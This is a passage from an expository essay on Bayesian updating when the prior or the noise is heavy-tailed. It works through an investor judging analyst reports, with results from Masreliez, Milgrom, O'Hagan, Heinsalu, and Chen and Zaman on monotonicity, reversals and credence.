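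This pattern follows from a rule: the posterior variance is the prior variance, σ0², times one minus the slope of the shift. C. J. Masreliez published a theorem containing this rule in 1975, and *Robust Filtering for Linear State-space Models with Non-propagating Outliers* (Spangl, 2025) restates it for several measurements at once. Under Gaussian noise the slope is constant, and so is the variance. Under Laplace noise the slope falls to zero but never below it, so the variance rises back to σ0² but never exceeds it. Under Cauchy noise the slope turns negative once the shift has passed its peak, so the variance equals σ0² at the report that moves her most and exceeds it for every more extreme report.

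The loss of confidence can be much larger when the receiver considers the source precise. Suppose the analyst's Cauchy errors have a scale of only 0.1 points, and the report is 3%. The investor's estimate becomes 1.76% and her variance 1.65. Her posterior has a tall, narrow peak just below 3%, where the analyst is right, and a low, broad one around 1%, where the analyst is badly wrong. Her estimate lies close to the dip between them, near 2%. Setting the derivative of the log-posterior to zero shows that two peaks can appear only when σ0 is more than twice σε. With equal scales, the posterior always has a single peak, and her doubt about the report only makes it wider.

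A similar effect occurs outside this model. *Heavy tailed priors* (2011) studies the estimation of proportions from binomial data, with a Cauchy prior on the log-odds. It fixes the observed proportion at one half and moves the centre of the prior away from it. The posterior variance does not change monotonically as the conflict between the prior and the data grows.

Engineers' approximations sometimes miss this increase in variance. In Spangl's two filters, the correction to the estimate grows with the surprise up to one threshold, then shrinks to zero at a second. Beyond the second threshold, the measurement changes neither the estimate nor its variance. Between the thresholds, Masreliez's formula gives a variance above the prior's. To avoid sudden jumps, one of the filters replaces the slope of the correction in that formula with a weight that is never negative. Its variance therefore can't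 exceed the prior's, and it understates the uncertainty between the thresholds.

Spangl also compared the three kinds of response in simulations. The standard Kalman filter responds linearly, a "robust least squares" filter caps the size of its correction, and Spangl's filters let the correction fall to zero as the surprise grows. When some measurements contained gross errors, Spangl's filters outperformed the other two. In one set-up, the gross errors had a variance of 100, compared with 2 and 0.5 for the ordinary errors in the two measurements. Measurements that bad contain very little information, so the test favors a rule that discards them. If the large surprises had come from sudden jumps in the state, discarding them would have been a serious mistake.

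### Between and beyond the Gaussian and the Laplace

The Gaussian and the Laplace both belong to the exponential-power family, also known as the Subbotin family, whose density is proportional to

exp(−|ε/σε|^b)

With b = 2 it is Gaussian, with a variance of σε²/2, and with b = 1 it is Laplace. For σε = 1 and a positive error, the score is

b × ε^(b−1)

The exponent b − 1 determines how the shift behaves for distant reports. At b = 2, the score is linear in the error. For b between 1 and 2, it grows more slowly than the error but has no upper limit. At b = 1 it is constant, and for b below 1 it falls towards zero as the error grows.

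Statisticians have sometimes described the whole range from 1 to 2 as giving an outlier bounded influence. With a Gaussian prior, that is true only at b = 1. Take b = 1.5 and a prior variance of one. For a distant report, the estimate θ1 approximately solves

θ1 = 1.5 × √(x − θ1)

The solution is a shift of 14 for a report of 100 and 149 for a report of 10,000. The shift falls from 14% to 1.5% of the report, so such an investor discounts extreme reports more heavily the larger they are. A large enough report can still move her by any amount.

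When b is below one, the shift shrinks toward zero as d grows, even though the tail does not follow a power law. At b = 0.5, the tail is heavy but lighter than that of any Student t distribution, and the shift falls roughly as 0.5/√d. Choy and Walker (2003), in *The extended exponential power distribution and Bayesian robustness*, show that an extension of this family has a kind of robustness that statisticians had thought was limited to the Student t and some stable distributions.

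When a source's precision is uncertain, the response to an extreme signal depends on how that precision is distributed. Choy and Smith (1997), in *On Robust Analysis of a Normal Location Parameter*, point out that the Laplace distribution, like the Student t, is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. If the variance follows an exponential distribution, the mixture is Laplace and the shift levels off as the signal grows more extreme. If the precision follows a gamma distribution, the mixture is a Student t and the shift vanishes. The investor therefore needs a view on how often the analyst is extremely unreliable.

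### Student t noise

For Student t noise with ν degrees of freedom, the score is

(ν + 1)ε / (νσε² + ε²)

It rises until the error reaches √ν scale units, then falls. When the error is much larger than that, the score is close to (ν + 1)/ε, and with a Gaussian prior the shift is

θ1 − θ0 ≈ (ν + 1)σ0²/d

Setting ν = 1 recovers the Cauchy limit of 2σ0²/d. The table compares the families for two very distant reports, with σ0 = σε = 1.

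| Noise | Shift at d = 100 | Shift at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential-power, b = 2 | 67 | 6,667 |
| Exponential-power, b = 1.5 | 14 | 149 |
| Exponential-power, b = 1 (Laplace) | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential-power, b = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Student t, ν = 10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Student t, ν = 1 (Cauchy) | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Chen and Zaman conclude that heavier tails make the shift decay faster as signals become more extreme. This holds from the Gaussian to the Laplace to the Cauchy, and within the exponential-power family, but it needs qualifying for power laws. The shifts for all three t distributions in the table shrink by a factor of 100 between the columns, because each falls as 1/d. A heavier tail makes the shift smaller at any given large distance, through the factor ν + 1, but does not make it fall faster.

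Tail weight also affects how far out the decline begins. Under t noise with ν = 10, a report of 10% moves the investor by about 1.1 points, slightly more than under Laplace noise, even though the shift eventually vanishes under t noise and not under Laplace noise. A report of 100% moves her by 0.11 points, about a ninth of the Laplace shift.

A heavier power-law tail can shrink the response only up to a limit. A density that falls as ε^(−p) has a finite total probability only if p is greater than one, and its score for large errors is p/ε. Under power-law noise, a receiver with a Gaussian prior therefore moves by more than σ0²/d in response to a sufficiently distant report. A Cauchy investor moves by about 2σ0²/d, so a heavier power-law tail could reduce her response by at most half.

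## When a more extreme signal is weaker evidence

Under Cauchy noise, a report of 2% raises the investor's estimate by 0.72 points, but a report of 10% raises it by only 0.20, so the more extreme report is weaker evidence. Her response otherwise looks normal, since both reports raise her estimate and neither raises it above the reported figure.

In the Gaussian model, the estimate moves in the signal's direction, lands between the prior mean and the signal, and rises whenever the signal rises. Other models can have some of these properties without the others. With Cauchy noise and a Gaussian prior, the estimate still moves in the signal's direction and lands between the prior mean and the signal, but it can fall as the signal rises. In the earlier example of the court ruling, the estimate always rose with the report but could land well past it.

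### Why the estimate stays between the prior mean and the signal

Chambers and Healy, in *Updating Toward the Signal*, prove that betweenness holds if the prior and the noise are both symmetric and single-peaked, and the noise is independent of the state. Their proof pairs states that are equally far above and below the prior's center. If the prior is centered at zero, growth of 3% and a fall of 3% are equally plausible before the report of 10%. Growth of 3% requires an error of 7 points and a fall of 3% requires an error of 13, and no symmetric, single-peaked noise makes 13 more likely than 7. The same is true of every such pair, so the estimate cannot drop below zero.

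To find the upper limit, we pair errors instead of states. The analyst is as likely to overstate growth by 3 points as to understate it by 3. True growth would be 7% in the first case and 13% in the second, and 7% is more likely under the prior. The expected error is therefore positive, so the estimate is below 10%.

Chambers and Healy assume that every variable has a finite mean, which rules out Cauchy noise. But their argument holds whenever the posterior mean is finite, which a Gaussian prior guarantees.

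Chambers and Healy show that, without the conditions on shape, any combination of prior mean, signal and posterior mean can arise from some prior and some symmetric, independent noise. Suppose profits can rise or fall by at most 2%, and the analyst is always wrong by exactly 10 percentage points, in a random direction. A report of a 9% rise then proves that profits fell by 1%, because the only other possibility, a 19% rise, is outside the range.

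It also matters whether the analyst's error is independent of growth. Suppose growth is equally likely to be anywhere between −4% and 4%. The analyst's error is uniform between −1 and 1 points when growth is within a point of zero, and uniform between −2 and 2 points otherwise. A report of 2% rules out growth below 1% and leaves everything from 1% to 4% equally likely, so the estimate is 2.5%. The distributions of growth and error are both symmetric and neither has a dip, but the estimate is higher than the report because the analyst is less accurate when growth is further from zero.

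### Two hypotheses

Monotonicity is easiest to study when only two states are possible, as with the court ruling, where θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The investor's odds after a report equal the likelihood ratio, which is the density of the report if θ = +1 divided by its density if θ = −1. With a noise scale of 1, the logarithm of this ratio is:

- Gaussian: (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x
- Laplace: |x + 1| − |x − 1|
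- Cauchy: log[(x² + 2x + 2)/(x² − 2x + 2)]

The table gives the odds in favor of +1.

| Report | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.41 | 17 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 403 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 485 million | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 7.4 | 1.04 |

Under Laplace noise, the log-likelihood ratio equals 2x up to a report of 1 and stays at 2 above that. For any report above 1, the error is two points larger under −1 than under +1, and two extra points of error always divide the likelihood by the same factor, e² or about 7.4.

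Under Cauchy noise, the derivative of the odds has the sign of 2 − x², so the odds peak at x = √2, at 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8 to 1. A report of 10 requires an error of 9 under one hypothesis and 11 under the other, and the Cauchy densities of those errors are in the ratio 122 to 82. Replacing x by 2/x leaves the odds unchanged, so a report of 10 carries exactly as much weight as a report of 0.2, and a report of 100 as much as one of 0.02.

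This affects the investor's decisions as well as her beliefs. Suppose she will buy shares only if the odds reach 4 to 1. Under Gaussian or Laplace noise, she buys after any report above 0.69. Under Cauchy noise, she buys after reports between 0.78 and 2.55, but not after higher ones. If she required odds of 6 to 1, no single report from this analyst would be enough under Cauchy noise.

### The monotone likelihood ratio property

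In the Gaussian column, the odds rise with every increase in the report. A family of signal distributions has the monotone likelihood ratio property if, for every pair of states, the density of the signal under the higher state divided by its density under the lower state never falls as the signal rises. In the strict version, the ratio always rises.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, proved that higher signals are always more favorable exactly when the strict form of this property holds. One signal is more favorable than another if, for every prior that leaves some doubt about the state, the state is at least as likely to exceed any given level after the first signal as after the second, and strictly more likely to exceed some levels. Economists call this relation between two distributions first-order stochastic dominance.

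Half of the proof is the two-hypothesis case. If the likelihood ratio for some pair of states fails to rise between two signals, a receiver who considers only those two states possible will not find the higher signal more favorable. The other half covers any prior. Under the property, the ratio of the posterior density after the higher signal to the posterior density after the lower one increases with θ. Both densities integrate to one, so the ratio must start below one and end above it. The higher signal therefore moves probability from states below the crossing point to states above it. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) uses the same argument to show that no quantile of the posterior, such as its median or 5th percentile, can fall as the signal rises.

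Requiring the result to hold for every prior is useful in applications. In Milgrom's model of a share market, identical risk-averse investors set a price equal to the expected return under an altered prior that gives extra weight to outcomes that would leave them poor. A more favorable report raises the expected return under every prior, including the altered one, so it must raise the price. With Cauchy errors, however, a better earnings report can lower the price.

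### Log-concave noise as the dividing line

Milgrom also shows that the property holds exactly when the score at every state never falls as the signal rises. For a signal that equals the state plus independent noise, the score depends only on the error, x − θ, and equals minus the slope of the log noise density. The score therefore never falls as the error rises exactly when the noise is log-concave, meaning that this slope never rises. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states this equivalence and lists the normal, exponential, uniform, logistic and extreme-value distributions as log-concave, and the Pareto and Cauchy distributions as not log-concave.

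Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, reduces the property to a test on three equally spaced errors, in which the squared density of the middle error must be at least the product of the densities of the outer two. For Cauchy errors of 9, 10 and 11, the densities are proportional to 1/82, 1/101 and 1/122. The square of the middle one is 1/10,201, which is less than the product of the outer two, 1/10,004, so the Cauchy density fails the test. For the investor, a report of 10% favors growth of 1% over no growth by a factor of 1.23, and a report of 11% favors it by a factor of 1.21. The Cauchy density satisfies the test for errors within one scale unit of zero, which is why a larger report is still stronger evidence when reports are small.

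Laplace noise is log-concave, but not strictly, because its log density is straight on either side of the peak. It has the monotone likelihood ratio property, but not the strict version. In the court case, reports of 1 and 100 are what Milgrom calls equivalent, meaning they lead to the same posterior.

Heavy-tailed noise always violates the property, because a log-concave density cannot have a heavy tail. Bounded noise can violate it too. In an example from Milgrom, a worker chooses an effort between 0 and 0.9, and luck adds either 0 or 1 to the firm's profit with equal probability. A profit of 0.9 proves that the worker made the greatest possible effort, but a profit of 1.0 proves that he made none. An employer who wants to reward effort should therefore pay him less for a profit of 1.0 than for a profit of 0.9.

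Bradley Efron proved in 1965 that if two independent quantities are both log-concave, a higher total makes higher values of each more likely. Saumard and Wellner review the theorem in *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), and *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) points out that log-concavity of one quantity is enough to make the other rise with the total. The investor's Gaussian prior is log-concave, so her estimate of growth never rises by more than the report does, but it is certain to rise only if the noise is also log-concave.

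Milgrom's theorem covers all priors at once, so if the noise violates the property, the theorem's conclusion must fail for some prior, but a higher report need not lower the estimate under a particular one. Suppose the prior is also Cauchy, centered at zero, and both it and the noise have a scale of one. The posterior is then symmetric about the midpoint between the prior's center and the report, so its mean is always half the report and rises with it. But the posterior's 10th percentile is −0.95 after a report of 0 and approaches −1.38 as the report grows, so an enormous report makes some bad outcomes more probable than a report of zero does.

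### When the lower signal is better news

Milgrom fixes the noise and asks what can happen under some prior. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, instead fix the prior and vary the noise. They show that for every prior with bounded support that leaves some doubt, there is a noise distribution and a pair of signals for which the lower signal is better news, meaning that the whole posterior after it dominates the one after the higher signal. The noise can be symmetric and single-peaked, so the conditions for betweenness do not rule out such reversals.

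Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, gives a simpler construction with one-sided noise. The signal is the state, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error between 0 and 2. The error's density falls linearly from 1 to 1/3 as the error goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1/3. After a signal of 2, the error must be between 1 and 2, where all errors are equally likely, so the posterior equals the prior. After a signal of 1, the error must be between 0 and 1, where smaller errors are more likely, so the posterior shifts toward high states. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.58 after a signal of 1 and 0.50 after a signal of 2.

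Heinsalu also proves that thick-tailed noise produces reversals over a wide range of signals, not just in specially chosen examples. If the state cannot exceed some limit, and the score of the noise declines once the error passes a certain size, then the lower of any two signals that exceed the limit by at least that size is better news. The score of Cauchy noise declines once the error passes one scale unit. So if the investor is certain that profits will rise by no more than one percentage point, and the analyst's errors are Cauchy with a scale of one point, any increase in a report already above 2% makes the news worse. Heinsalu counts exponential noise among the cases covered, but its score is constant, so those signals are equally good news.

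Heinsalu leaves open whether a complete reversal can occur when both the state and the noise are unbounded. A complete reversal cannot occur with the investor's Gaussian prior and Cauchy noise. A report of 10% gives her a lower estimate than a report of 5%, but it also makes growth above 7% more probable. For states far beyond both reports, the two reports have almost the same likelihood. Bayes' rule divides that likelihood by the probability she gave the report in advance, which is much smaller for 10%. The 10% report therefore makes both extremely high and extremely low states more probable, so neither posterior dominates the other.

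The same reasoning applies to selection by a cutoff, which Lagziel and Lehrer studied in 2019 and Heinsalu connects with reversals. Suppose half of the applicants for a grant are good (+1) and half are bad (−1), and each score is the applicant's quality plus Cauchy noise with a scale of 1. If the funder accepts everyone who scores above 0.7, good applicants make up 78% of those accepted. If it raises the cutoff to 10, they make up only 55%, because it then mostly selects people whose scores contain very large errors.

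Heinsalu's main application is tax evasion, where a low declaration can indicate hidden wealth. In data from Alstadsæter and colleagues, people in the lowest tenth of disclosed wealth had more total wealth than those in the next tenth. Artavanis and colleagues inferred people's incomes from the credit a bank had extended to them. In the three lowest bands of declared income, people who declared less tended to earn more. These findings support the reversal, but they are poor evidence that heavy-tailed noise causes it. Taxpayers choose what to declare, and Heinsalu notes that the probability of hiding wealth rises with wealth, so the gap between declared and true wealth depends on true wealth.

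### Does a less precise signal always count for less?

Monotonicity concerns different signals from the same source, but one can also compare the same signal from sources of different precision. With Gaussian distributions, the signal moves the receiver less when its source is less precise. Economists use this result to explain why people underreact to information they perceive imperfectly.

Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, shows how far the result extends. One symmetric noise density is more precise than another if the ratio of the first to the second never rises as the error grows in either direction. Vaeth proves that the more precise source brings the estimate at least as close to the signal as the less precise source does, for every signal and every symmetric, log-concave prior. Conversely, if one noise density always brings the estimate at least as close to the signal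 as another does under all such priors, both densities must be symmetric and the first must be more precise.

The noise itself need not be log-concave. Widening a Student t or Cauchy distribution makes it less precise in Vaeth's sense. Vaeth assumes finite means, which the Cauchy lacks, but the proof still works for Cauchy noise when the prior is Gaussian. An investor who thinks the analyst is less accurate therefore responds less to every report, although her response to distant reports hardly depends on accuracy. After a report of 10%, the shift is 0.206 if the analyst's errors have a scale of 0.1 and 0.204 if they have a scale of 1.

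Vaeth's ranking can also compare different families at the same scale. The ratio of the Laplace density to the Cauchy density is proportional to e^(−ε)(1 + ε²) for positive errors, and the derivative of this expression is −(1 − ε)²e^(−ε), which is never positive. Laplace noise is therefore more precise than Cauchy noise, and the investor responds to it at least as strongly at every distance. The ranking does not order the Gaussian and the Cauchy, because the ratio of the Gaussian density to the Cauchy density rises until the error reaches one scale unit and then falls. If the investor's prior is very narrow, a report of 0.5% moves her 1.6 times as far under Cauchy noise as under Gaussian noise.

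If the prior is symmetric and single-peaked but not log-concave, a more precise source can have less influence. In Vaeth's counterexample, the prior is flat from −9 to 11 except for a triangular peak around its mean of 1. After a signal of 0, the estimate is 2/15 if the noise is uniform within one unit, and 1/11 if it is uniform within five. The precise signal confines the receiver to a range where the prior slopes up towards its peak, which pulls her estimate away from the signal. The imprecise signal covers the whole peak and much of the plateau, so the slope affects her estimate less.

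### Testing the everyday examples

Cunningham lists five everyday situations in which increasingly good news eventually becomes bad news, and suggests that in each the noise has a fatter tail than the quantity of interest. This explanation fits A/B tests best, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. A measured improvement of 2%, with a margin of error of one percentage point, is persuasive, but an improvement of 50% with the same margin suggests that somebody set up the test incorrectly.

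The stated margin covers only sampling error, which is close to Gaussian because the estimate averages over many users. If that were the only source of error, the 50% result would be overwhelming evidence of a large effect. Cunningham attributes the suspicion to implementation errors, and argues that their distribution has an even fatter tail than the fat-tailed distribution of true effects. Such errors are heavy-tailed noise in the sense used here, though Cunningham offers no data on how often extreme errors or extreme true effects occur.

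A suspiciously low price fits Cunningham's conditions less well. We can divide a discount into a genuine bargain and compensation for a hidden defect. Sellers are rarely very generous, whereas a fake may be worth nothing, so a huge discount points to a defect. The tails meet Cunningham's condition, but the two parts are not independent, because the seller knows about the defect and sets the price accordingly.

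In the medical example, by contrast, a more extreme signal is stronger evidence of a causal effect. If users of a drug have 5% more babies with birth defects, the likely explanation is that they differed from other women to begin with, but if the figure is 500%, the drug is probably the cause. This is because the effect has a fat-tailed distribution, while the noise, which here comes from selection, cannot account for an extreme result.

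Cunningham models waiting for a bus, which involves no noisy measurement, by giving the bus a Gaussian arrival time. For someone who knows that the bus has not yet come, the expected remaining wait falls steadily as time passes. Zou shows that this wait never increases for any log-concave distribution of arrival times. In Cunningham's model, turning up later can mean a longer expected wait only once the person might have missed the bus. Suppose the arrival time has a standard deviation of two minutes and the next bus comes 20 minutes after the first is due. Someone who turns up 3.5 minutes early can expect to wait about 4.5 minutes, and someone who turns up three minutes late about 16. The later person's expected wait is longer because they have probably missed the first bus, even though all the tails are Gaussian.

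In the last example, each detail in a biography makes its subject seem more impressive, until the reader starts to doubt the biographer. This can happen even if no single detail is extreme. The biographer chose all the details, so their errors have a common cause, and the reader suspects bias in the source rather than heavy tails in its errors.

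## Whether the signal or the prior gives way

An extreme report leaves the investor's estimate close to her prior mean if growth is Gaussian and the errors are Cauchy, but moves it close to the reported figure if growth is Cauchy and the errors are Gaussian. The same calculation gives both results.

### Exchanging the surprise and the error

When θ0 = 0, the report x is the sum of the surprise θ and the error ε. The posterior density of the surprise is proportional to f(θ) ℓ(x − θ). Substituting θ = x − ε gives the posterior density of the error, which is proportional to ℓ(ε) f(x − ε). This is the first expression with the prior and noise densities exchanged. Philip Dawid drew attention to this symmetry in 1973. Exchanging the two densities turns every theorem about ignoring an extreme signal into a theorem about abandoning the prior.

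The earlier results for a Gaussian prior therefore also apply to a heavy-tailed prior with Gaussian noise, once the surprise and the error are swapped. With unit scales, a Gaussian prior and Cauchy noise, the investor splits a report of 10% into a surprise of 0.20 points and an error of 9.80. With a Cauchy prior and Gaussian noise, the surprise is 9.80 points and the error 0.20. If a Laplace distribution replaces the Cauchy, the parts are 9 points and 1 point, and the larger part is the one with the Laplace distribution. Chen and Zaman derive their formulas for heavy-tailed priors by swapping θ0 with x and σ0 with σε.

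### When the posterior returns to the prior

Dawid also gave conditions under which the whole posterior, and not just its mean, converges to the prior as the signal grows. Andrade and O’Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, restate them. For a prior centered at zero, they are:

1. For any fixed h, ℓ(x + h)/ℓ(x) tends to one as x grows.
2. Far enough out, the noise density never rises above a fixed multiple of its value at a smaller error.
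3. The integral ∫ k(θ) f(θ) dθ is finite, where k(θ) is the largest value that ℓ(x − θ)/ℓ(x) can take for any x.

The result depends mainly on the first condition. Dividing the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by ℓ(x) leaves the posterior unchanged, so the report affects the posterior only through the ratio ℓ(x − θ)/ℓ(x). If this ratio tends to one for every state, the report no longer helps distinguish between states. The third condition ensures that very distant states, for which the ratio converges slowly, don't keep any weight in the limit. For Cauchy noise, k(θ) grows like θ², so the prior must have a finite variance. Gaussian and Laplace priors meet this requirement, but a Cauchy prior doesn't.

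Finding k(θ) can be awkward, but Anthony O'Hagan showed in 1979 that one can often avoid it. Suppose the noise density is positive and continuous, with tails that fall steadily and a logarithm that flattens out in the tail. Then for large θ, k(θ) is at most a constant multiple of 1/ℓ(θ), so it is enough to check that ∫ f(θ)/ℓ(θ) dθ is finite.

Laplace noise fails the first condition, because ℓ(x − θ)/ℓ(x) tends to e^(θ/σε) instead of one. As long as the prior falls quickly enough, the posterior converges to a density proportional to

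f(θ) × e^(θ/σε)

which is the prior tilted towards higher states. For a Gaussian prior, this tilt produces the constant shift of σ0²/σε.

O'Hagan also proved that Gaussian noise is never rejected, whatever the prior. For two states θ1 < θ2, the likelihood ratio in favor of the higher one is

exp[(θ2 − θ1)(x − (θ1 + θ2)/2)/σε²]

This grows without limit as x increases, so the odds between the two states never return to their prior value. A prior with very thin tails only slows the movement. If the prior density is proportional to exp(−θ⁴) and σε = 1, a report of 1,000% moves the investor's estimate by 6.3 points and a report of 1,000,000% moves it by 63.

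### Credence

In 1990 O'Hagan introduced the term "credence" for the property that settles such conflicts when the tails are power laws. A density that falls like |x|^(−c) has credence c. A Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has credence ν + 1, so the Cauchy (ν = 1) has credence 2. When two sources disagree badly enough, the receiver believes the one with higher credence, which has thinner tails.

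Andrade and O'Hagan extend the idea to regularly varying tails, which are power laws multiplied by a factor that changes more slowly than any power, such as a logarithm. They give lighter tails infinite credence and let the left and right tails differ. For example, an investor who thinks that analysts sometimes wildly overstate growth but never wildly understate it would dismiss an absurdly high report and take an absurdly low one seriously. In a 2015 paper, Desgagné uses log-Pareto tails, which are heavier than those of any Student t distribution and have a credence of one, the lowest possible.

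Andrade and O'Hagan point out that variance usually determines how much weight a source gets, but in a conflict it is tail weight that matters. A rough calculation shows how large the conflict has to be. When both tails are power laws, an extreme report has two main explanations. Either the report is about right, which requires a surprise of about x, or growth is ordinary, which requires an error of about x. The odds in favor of the first are therefore close to

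f(x) / ℓ(x)

As an example, let the prior be a t distribution with ν = 3 and a scale of one percentage point, and let the analyst's errors be Cauchy with a scale of 0.1 points. The analyst is much more precise than the prior but has lower credence, because the Cauchy distribution has heavier tails. If the analyst reports 10%, the odds that the report is about right are roughly even. They fall to about 1 to 9 at 30% and 1 to 96 at 100%. If the scale of the analyst's errors were 100 times smaller, the odds would not be even until the report reached about 100%.

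Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, use a condition based on the same ratio. For noise with a power-law tail, the posterior converges to the prior if f(x)/ℓ(x) tends to zero. This condition is simpler and weaker than Dawid's integral condition. Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem, which verifies Dawid's conditions, requires the prior's credence to exceed the noise's by more than one, whereas the ratio condition requires only that it be larger.

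The difference matters for the opinion shift. Suppose the prior is a t distribution with ν = 2 (credence 3) and the noise is Cauchy (credence 2), both with unit scales. For a large report x, the probability that the analyst is about right is close to π/x. At a report of 1,000%, this is only 0.3%, but it still raises the investor's posterior mean by about three points, which is 0.3% of 1,000. As the report grows, her posterior converges to her prior, while her posterior mean stays about 3.1 points above her prior mean. With ν = 1.5, her posterior still converges to her prior, but her mean rises without limit, roughly as the square root of the report. Her mean returns to the prior mean only if x f(x)/ℓ(x) tends to zero, which for pure power laws takes exactly the extra unit of credence in Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem.

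All these results assume that the signal is the state plus an error. Andrade and O'Hagan show that if the receiver wants to learn a scale instead, such as how volatile profits are, an extreme reading never loses all its influence. Suppose volatility is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the change in profits equals volatility times a standard Cauchy variable. After an enormous change, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the higher volatility, and they would be the same if the change were a thousand times larger.

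### Nine combinations of prior and noise

Chen and Zaman classify all nine pairings of prior and noise distributions, where each is Gaussian, Laplace or Cauchy. The table gives the opinion shift for a large positive deviation d.

| Prior | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ0²d/(σ0² + σε²) | σ0²/σε | 2σ0²/d |
| Laplace | d − σε²/σ0 | depends on the scales | 4σ0²/d |
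| Cauchy | d − 2σε²/d | d − 4σε²/d | σ0d/(σ0 + σε) |

Dawid's symmetry links each entry above the diagonal to one below it. The two entries containing a 4 differ from Chen and Zaman's, which have a 2. For a Laplace prior with Cauchy noise, the 4 comes from the earlier result, prior variance times score. Chen and Zaman get 2 because their appendix cuts off a series for the exponential integral too early, and keeping the next terms restores the 4. With unit scales, a report of 100% moves the investor's estimate by 0.040 points, compared with 0.020 under their formula. They derive the case of a Cauchy prior with Laplace noise by swapping the prior and the noise, so it contains the same error. The error does not affect which pairings make the shift vanish.

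When the prior and the signal are both Gaussian or both Cauchy, updating is linear at every distance. Chen and Zaman suggest that this is because both distributions are stable, meaning that the sum of two independent variables from the family stays in the family. They are right, and the same holds for any symmetric stable distribution with index α (2 for the Gaussian, 1 for the Cauchy). The posterior mean moves a fraction σ0^α/(σ0^α + σε^α) of the way from the prior's center to the signal. The Laplace isn't stable, and its shift is linear only when the two scales are equal.

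### Is it overreaction to accept an extreme signal?

Chen and Zaman use "overreaction" for a Laplace prior with Gaussian noise, a Cauchy prior with Gaussian or Laplace noise, and a Laplace prior with narrower Laplace noise. In each case the estimate approaches an extreme signal but never passes it, because the prior and the noise are both symmetric and single-peaked.

The label "overreaction" is misleading, because in finance it usually means responding to news more strongly than the evidence justifies, so that the response later reverses. An investor whose assumptions are correct has no such tendency. Across all the times she receives a particular report, the true figure on average equals her estimate, even if that estimate is very close to the report.

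She overreacts if her prior has a heavier tail than the true distribution of growth. Suppose growth and errors are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of one point, but she assumes growth follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of one point. After a report of 2%, her estimate is 1.28%, while true growth averages 1.00%. After a report of 5%, her estimate is 4.56%, while true growth averages 2.50%. Her mistake is in her prior, and no one could detect it from her response to the report without knowing the true distribution of growth.

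Chen and Zaman say that the behavior isn't irrational. They attribute it to a signal whose noise is much smaller than the prior's uncertainty, as when a trader who knows little about a stock sees an earnings report. That explanation fits the Laplace–Laplace case but not the Cauchy prior with Gaussian noise, where the estimate approaches the signal whatever the scales. In their plotted example, the noise is twice as wide as the prior (σ0 = 1 and σε = 2), yet a report of 10% still produces an estimate of 9.1%, compared with 2% for a Gaussian prior of the same scale.

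### Laplace prior, Laplace noise

When both distributions are Laplace, neither has a heavier kind of tail, and the scales decide the outcome. For a distant report, Laplace noise multiplies the prior by e^(θ/σε). A Laplace prior tilted in this way falls at the rate 1/σ0 − 1/σε above θ0 and 1/σ0 + 1/σε below it. If the prior is narrower than the noise, both rates are positive, and the mean of this limiting posterior is the difference between their reciprocals:

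θ1 − θ0 → 1/(1/σ0 − 1/σε) − 1/(1/σ0 + 1/σε) = 2σ0²σε/(σε² − σ0²)

This agrees with Chen and Zaman's limit. If the prior is wider than the noise, the tilted prior grows without bound, so the limit does not exist. In that case, swapping the prior and noise distributions shows that the estimate falls short of the report by 2σε²σ0/(σ0² − σε²). The table gives the exact shift in percentage points.

| Report | σ0 = 1, σε = 2 | σ0 = σε | σ0 = 2, σε = 1 |
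|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 5.00 | 8.70 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 50.00 | 98.67 |

When the prior and the noise have nearly equal scales, a small difference between them barely affects the investor's response to ordinary reports but determines her response to extreme ones. Suppose the prior's scale is 1 and the noise's is 1.1, a difference that would be very hard to establish from data. A report of 10% shifts her estimate by 4.1 points, which is close to an even split, but no report, however large, can shift it by more than 10.5 points. If the scales are swapped, a report of 1,000% shifts it by 989.5 points.

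### Cauchy prior, Cauchy noise

If the surprise and the error have the same distribution, they are interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of the gap. This is true of any distribution for which the posterior mean exists. With unit scales, an investor who hears a report of 10% therefore estimates 5% whether she assumes two Gaussians, two Laplaces or two Cauchys. Her posterior standard deviation, however, is 0.71 points with the Gaussians, 3.2 with the Laplaces and 5.1 with the Cauchys.

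With two Gaussians, she is confident that growth is near 5%. With two Laplaces, the exponents −|θ| and −|10 − θ| add up to the same total for every θ between 0 and 10, so her posterior is flat over that range, which contains 91% of the probability. With two Cauchys, the posterior is proportional to

1 / [(1 + θ²)(1 + (10 − θ)²)]

The denominator is 676 at θ = 5 and falls to its minimum of 100 at θ = 0.10 and θ = 9.90. The posterior therefore has peaks next to the prior mean and next to the report, and it is almost seven times as high at those peaks as at 5%, the investor's supposed best estimate. She assigns a 37% probability to growth within two points of zero, 37% to growth within two points of 10%, and only 11% to growth between 3% and 7%.

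The posterior has two peaks once the report exceeds 2%, and the dip between them deepens as the report grows. In the limit, the posterior becomes an equal mixture of two Cauchy distributions, one centered at the prior mean and one at the report. The investor then believes that either the company or the analyst is far from ordinary, and considers the two equally likely.

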